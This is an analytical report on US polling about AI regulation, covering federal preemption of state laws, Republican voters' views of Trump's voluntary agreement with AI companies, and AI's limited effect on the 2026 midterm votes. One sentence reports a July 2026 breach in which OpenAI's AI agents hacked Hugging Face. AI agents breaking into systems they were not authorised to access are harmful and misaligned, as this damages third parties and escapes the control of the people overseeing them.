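TechNet, a network of technology executives that supports national rules, commissioned two polls from Morning Consult with the opposite framing. The *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) polled 2,065 registered voters in June 2025, during the debate over the moratorium. After a series of questions about AI laws, 76% preferred "a single national development policy" and 24% preferred 50 states mandating their own. Results were similar across the parties. Republicans were slightly more concerned than Democrats (72% to 65%) that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to beat China.

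The November 2025 poll had nearly the same result. TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) reports that 76% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats wanted a single policy. These figures exclude leaners.

The wording favoured that answer. The question offered a choice between one policy and fifty, with no option for both federal and state rules. It also had no "don't know" option, although up to 23% of respondents chose "don't know" on other questions. Before answering, respondents read a series of statements about competition with China, struggling start-ups and the more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. Only one question in the series included an argument for state laws.

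However, the statements seem to have had little effect. When TechNet asked the same question earlier in the November survey, 71% of all voters chose a national policy, compared with 75% at the end. Even the earlier question came after questions about China, but most voters probably do prefer one national policy to fifty state ones when those are the only choices.

That preference doesn't amount to support for preemption. In the same survey, 70% of voters agreed that national standards would be crucial for companies operating in several states, and that each state would still have room to address its residents' concerns. TechNet's main question also didn't specify what the national policy would contain, so voters who want strict federal rules and voters who want almost none could both choose it.

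Less than a month later, Morning Consult ran another poll for a sponsor on the other side, the Tech Oversight Project. The pollster told 1,800 registered voters that Trump had signed an order restricting state AI laws. Of these voters, 57% said states should be able to pass such laws "so they can address local needs and concerns", and 24% said states should be prohibited from doing so, to spare companies a patchwork of regulations. TechNet's 71% and this 57% add up to 128%, so if opinion stayed the same between the polls, at least 28% of voters wanted a single national policy and also wanted states to be able to pass AI laws. The Tech Oversight Project's results are for all voters, so they can't show whether this was also true of Republicans.

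Polls from 2026 also found that majorities sided with the states. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that in January, 62% of voters said states should be free to regulate AI use in businesses and at home. It also reports strong support for regulating AI among Republican-aligned voters, meaning Trump voters and conservatives who didn't vote in 2024. In June, the Tech Oversight Project reported that a wide majority in Obernolte's California district opposed weakening AI laws. Obernolte is a Republican, but many voters in his district aren't, and supporters of his bill would reject the word "weaken."

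### Whether Republicans are defending the states or asking for rules

Some Republicans may oppose preemption because they think states have a right to make their own laws, a long-standing conservative principle. Others may object to having no rules, and would accept a strong federal law in place of state ones. Questions about the moratorium can't distinguish between these motives, because people with either one would oppose it.

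In the May 2025 Echelon Insights poll for Common Sense Media, 53% of all voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately, according to a compilation by Public Citizen, an advocacy group. But 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, which suggests that most people who want state laws don't oppose federal regulation.

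A better test is to ask whether states should still be able to add rules once a federal law exists. Demand Progress did this twice at the end of its November survey:

| Choice | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| One national standard that states cannot add to | 46% | 24% |
| A minimum federal standard that states can add to | 38% | 61% |
| With a federal standard, it makes sense to prevent states from regulating AI | 40% | 22% |
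| Even with a minimum federal standard, states should be able to add rules | 44% | 64% |

Republicans leaned towards a single national standard on one question and towards state powers on the other. About 1,500 people answered these questions. If a third of them were Republicans, a lead of less than about 10 points could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that Republicans were closely divided. Democrats, by contrast, favoured additional state rules by large margins on both questions. Many Republicans would apparently accept blocking state laws if a federal standard came with it, and a similar number would not.

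These answers may exaggerate Republican support for a single standard, because the three preceding questions all described preemption as a Republican policy that Democrats were trying to block. On the other hand, neither question offered a strong federal law. One left the standard's contents unspecified, and the other mentioned only transparency requirements for major AI companies. A Republican who wouldn't give up state laws in return for transparency might give them up for mandatory safety testing.

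A pollster could test this by randomly assigning Republicans to read about one of three federal laws: one that only blocks state rules, one that requires transparency, or one that requires safety tests at least as strict as any state's. Each group would then say whether states should be allowed to go further. If opposition to preemption fell sharply as the federal law became stricter, the lack of rules would be the main objection. If it barely changed, states' rights would be the better explanation. None of these pollsters has run that experiment, and with Trump arguing against comprehensive federal regulation, Republican voters haven't had to make the choice in practice either.

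## How far Republican voters differ from their party's AI policy, and whether it affects their votes

Most Republican voters want binding rules for AI companies, while Trump relies on voluntary promises. But many of his voters share his concern about China or have no opinion on how he is handling AI. There is little sign that the disagreement makes them vote for Democrats.

### Trump's policy and the September 2026 agreement

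Since returning to office in 2025, Trump has promoted AI as a source of investment and jobs. Claims Journal reports that he opposes slowing data centre construction because he believes a slowdown would endanger the US lead over China. His hands-off approach came under pressure in 2026 after several security breaches, including one in July in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

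On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to set up internal controls, work with an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the agreement "morally binding".

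The agreement sets no penalties for companies that break their promises, 商傳媒 reports. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, but for now the United States is sticking to self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The independent audits are part of what Republican voters told ARI they wanted in May, but most also wanted the law to require security testing.

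### The argument among Republicans

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is one of the best-known voices of the tech right. He argues that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created, and that people have a moral obligation to develop and spread it. David Sacks, an AI investor who was Trump's adviser on AI, makes the more practical case that the government should help US companies win by removing red tape and making the country the easiest place to build AI infrastructure.

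The Republican critics have different objections. Senator Josh Hawley argues that AI works against "the working man" and gives power to a rich elite. Steve Bannon, a right-wing Trump ally, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both called for federal action on AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn opposed the moratorium because it would have overridden Tennessee's protections for children and creative artists before Congress had passed any of its own. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, also opposes preemption and tried unsuccessfully to pass an AI "bill of rights" in his state.

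In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies tested some of these arguments on voters. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, with a national sample and larger samples in six states. They chose states that had important elections coming up or already had strong AI rules, and classed five as Republican (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and one, Michigan, as closely divided. Respondents read statements by public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names.

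| Speaker | Argument | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against workers and empowers an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks | The country must cut red tape and help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and spreading it is a moral duty | 32% |

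These figures cover all voters, so they don't show what Republicans thought. Some of the statements are also easier to accept than others. Few people would object to moral discernment, but agreeing with Andreessen means ranking AI at least as high as electricity. Comparing Hawley with Sacks is more useful because both made strong political claims. Hawley's got 9 points more agreement, but more voters agreed with Sacks than disagreed (35% to 21%), so the case for building AI quickly has some appeal, even though Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are generally sceptical of it.

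### How many Republicans fault Trump on AI

In the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all. A third of Republicans agreed, 商傳媒 reports.

In the same poll, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, so at least 28% wanted it but didn't fault the administration. That is almost half of those who wanted stricter regulation. Some may blame Congress or the companies instead. Others may have thought Trump was already acting, since the poll took place in the week after he announced the voluntary agreement.

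*Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, also found that Republicans were much less likely to approve of Trump's handling of AI than of his overall performance. The published results don't name a sponsor or pollster, so an advocacy group may have paid for the survey, and its figures need more caution than those from Reuters/Ipsos.

| Question | Approve | Disapprove | Not sure |
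|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's performance as president | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Trump's handling of AI policy | 40% | 18% | 42% |

The 37-point difference in approval comes almost entirely from the "not sure" answers, because fewer Republicans disapproved of Trump on AI than disapproved of him in general. Among those who took a side on AI, 69% approved, only 8 points below his overall approval.

The survey found a wider gap on priorities. On AI, 73% of Republicans put safety first and 18% put innovation first. But only 28% thought Trump prioritized safety, while 42% thought he prioritized innovation and 30% were unsure. Many Republicans therefore seem either to know that Trump's priorities differ from theirs and not hold it against him, or not to know what his priorities are.

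Just 19% of all likely voters approved of Trump on AI, compared with the 31% of adults that Labow reports from AP-NORC's poll later that month. A prominent "not sure" option, which 29% of likely voters chose, could explain much of the difference.

### Where Trump voters agree with him

Trump's voters agree with him most on competition with China, though they are divided even on that. Politico's May 2026 survey, reported in *Poll*, separated Trump voters who identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from those who don't.

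| Answer | MAGA Trump voters | Other Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42% | 51% |
| The administration has done enough to keep the US ahead on AI | 55% | 43% |
| Make AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster | 42% | 54% |

Another 42% of MAGA Trump voters wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump's most loyal supporters were therefore evenly split on his main argument against regulation. This question is a stronger test than the usual questions about safety and innovation because its wording included the possibility that China could gain from US caution.

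Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents in Politico's September poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of China and other countries. Many of them apparently take the danger seriously but think letting another country lead would also be dangerous.

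Most Trump voters also agree with him that the federal government should write the rules. In the May survey, 59% wanted federal rules and 24% wanted to leave them to the states, a wider margin than among Kamala Harris voters (51% to 27%). This is consistent with the opposition to the moratorium, which would have blocked state rules without creating federal ones. Dean Ball, the lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters mostly don't believe that no regulation is the best outcome.

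### Whether Republicans would punish a candidate over AI

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on voting. They asked each respondent whether a policy position would make them more or less likely to vote for a candidate for Congress in their district. The survey randomly assigned the candidate's party and one of three positions:

- making AI companies liable for harm to children
- limiting state regulation of AI
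- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres

Each combination's score is the share of respondents who were more likely to support the candidate minus the share who were less likely. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so differences between their scores show which positions voters preferred.

Trump voters strongly favoured Republican candidates who supported liability for harm to children. Nationally, Republican-aligned voters were fairly neutral about the other two positions. But in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they viewed Republican candidates who supported preemption very negatively, while in Democratic states they favoured them.

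The contrast between Republican and Democratic states is less certain than the result on liability. Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way after noticing that Republicans in the six states they chose differed from Republicans elsewhere, and patterns that researchers find by dividing up their data are more likely to be due to chance. Republicans in Michigan also had one of the strongest reactions against preemption, although the report concludes that preemption doesn't hurt Republican candidates in closely divided states.

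Toscano and Stone infer that Republican politicians in strongly Republican states could lose significant voter support if they back preemption. They also warn that what people say about changing their vote should be "taken with a grain of salt". There are several reasons to expect far fewer people to switch than say they might.

The question didn't mention an opponent, and a Republican who dislikes a candidate's position on AI may dislike the Democrat's positions on taxes, immigration and abortion much more. "Less likely" can also mean a very small change, and some people may choose it just to show that they dislike the policy. The survey also told everyone the candidate's position, which many real voters never learn.

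These effects multiply. Suppose 30% of Republicans say a position makes them less likely to vote for their party's candidate, and their chance of doing so falls from 97% to 92%. The candidate then loses 1.5% of Republican voters. If only one in five Republican voters hears about the position, the loss is 0.3%.

That could still decide a very close race. It could also matter more in a Republican primary, where voters can reject a candidate without helping a Democrat. An experiment in which voters chose between two candidates with positions on several issues would better estimate how many votes AI policy could change.

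### How much AI weighs with voters

In late September 2026, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). That figure covers voters of all parties and measures which position they prefer, not how much the issue affects their choice of candidate.

Few voters appear to consider AI a top issue. In a July 2026 survey for the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% of voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% called it the second biggest, while 45% put the cost of living in their top two. Even if a third of the voters surveyed were Republicans and only Republicans named AI, just 12% of Republicans would have put it in their top two. Shortly before the midterm elections, AP-NORC also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes'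 *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Such questions may understate AI's influence, because some voters experience its effects as economic problems. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to US workers, while 60% said the same of illegal immigration. People who blame data centres for their electricity bills may tell a pollster that their main concern is the cost of living.

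If AI were pulling voters away from the Republicans, one would expect a clear Democratic lead on the issue. Polls disagree about whether there is one:

| Poll | Democrats better on AI | Republicans better on AI | Didn't pick a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | 23% | 21% | 56% |

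Two other September polls are just as hard to reconcile. The New York Times and Siena found that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats on AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), but Rasmussen Reports found a "significant advantage" for Democrats (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*).

The polls disagree partly because of their answer options. AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, and 39% did, the largest group. When a poll pushes people to choose, many probably name the party they already support. In Quinnipiac's poll, Democrats led by 13 points on AI and by 12 points on which party voters wanted to control the House, so AI gave them almost no advantage beyond their general lead.

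Some Republicans do prefer the other party on AI. Fox News found that 13% of them thought Democrats would handle it better.

### The November 2026 midterms

In April, 13% of Republicans preferred Democrats on AI. In November, 93% of Republicans (excluding leaners) voted Republican for the House and 6% voted Democratic, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), a poll of about 79,500 voters. If the April figure still held in November, more than half of the Republicans who preferred Democrats on AI stayed with their party.

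These results also limit how many votes Republican candidates could have lost among their own voters because of AI. Republicans made up 33% of the electorate, so the 6% of them who voted Democratic were about 2% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so these voters moved the margin by about 4 points. Even if AI had caused every Republican defection, it would explain less than half of the Democrats' lead of about 10 points among everyone in the poll.

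AI's real share must be much smaller, because some voters always cross party lines and many had other reasons to do so in 2026. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad, or whose finances had worsened, favoured Democrats. But the calculation leaves out Republicans who did not vote and people who no longer called themselves Republican.

The defections came mostly from Republicans outside the MAGA movement, 15% of whom voted Democratic, compared with 1% of MAGA Republicans. In Politico's May survey, Trump voters outside the movement were also more worried about jobs and keener on safety. But they probably disagree with Trump about many other things, so the pattern is only weak evidence that AI affected their votes.

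Campaign spending offers little more evidence of whether AI policy affects votes. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. The most the network spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

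However, most Republicans backed by Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, also lost in the closest races. This suggests it was a bad year for Republicans whichever side of the AI debate supported them. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine losses for candidates supported by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs in the first twelve competitive races with a result. But about $170 million of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*), so the losses reveal little about AI.

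Data centres had a more visible role. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger about them contributed to Democratic victories. CBS News found that in Ohio's Senate race, voters who opposed a data centre in their community favoured the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. But Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want limits on data centres, so the same pattern would appear even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. To find an effect, a pollster would need to compare people who voted the same way in 2024 but disagreed about data centres.

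Ballot measures let voters reject data centres without voting against their party. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, though such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Candidates from both parties also campaigned against AI expansion, according to Claims Journal, so Republicans who disliked Trump's policy could often vote for a Republican candidate who shared their view.
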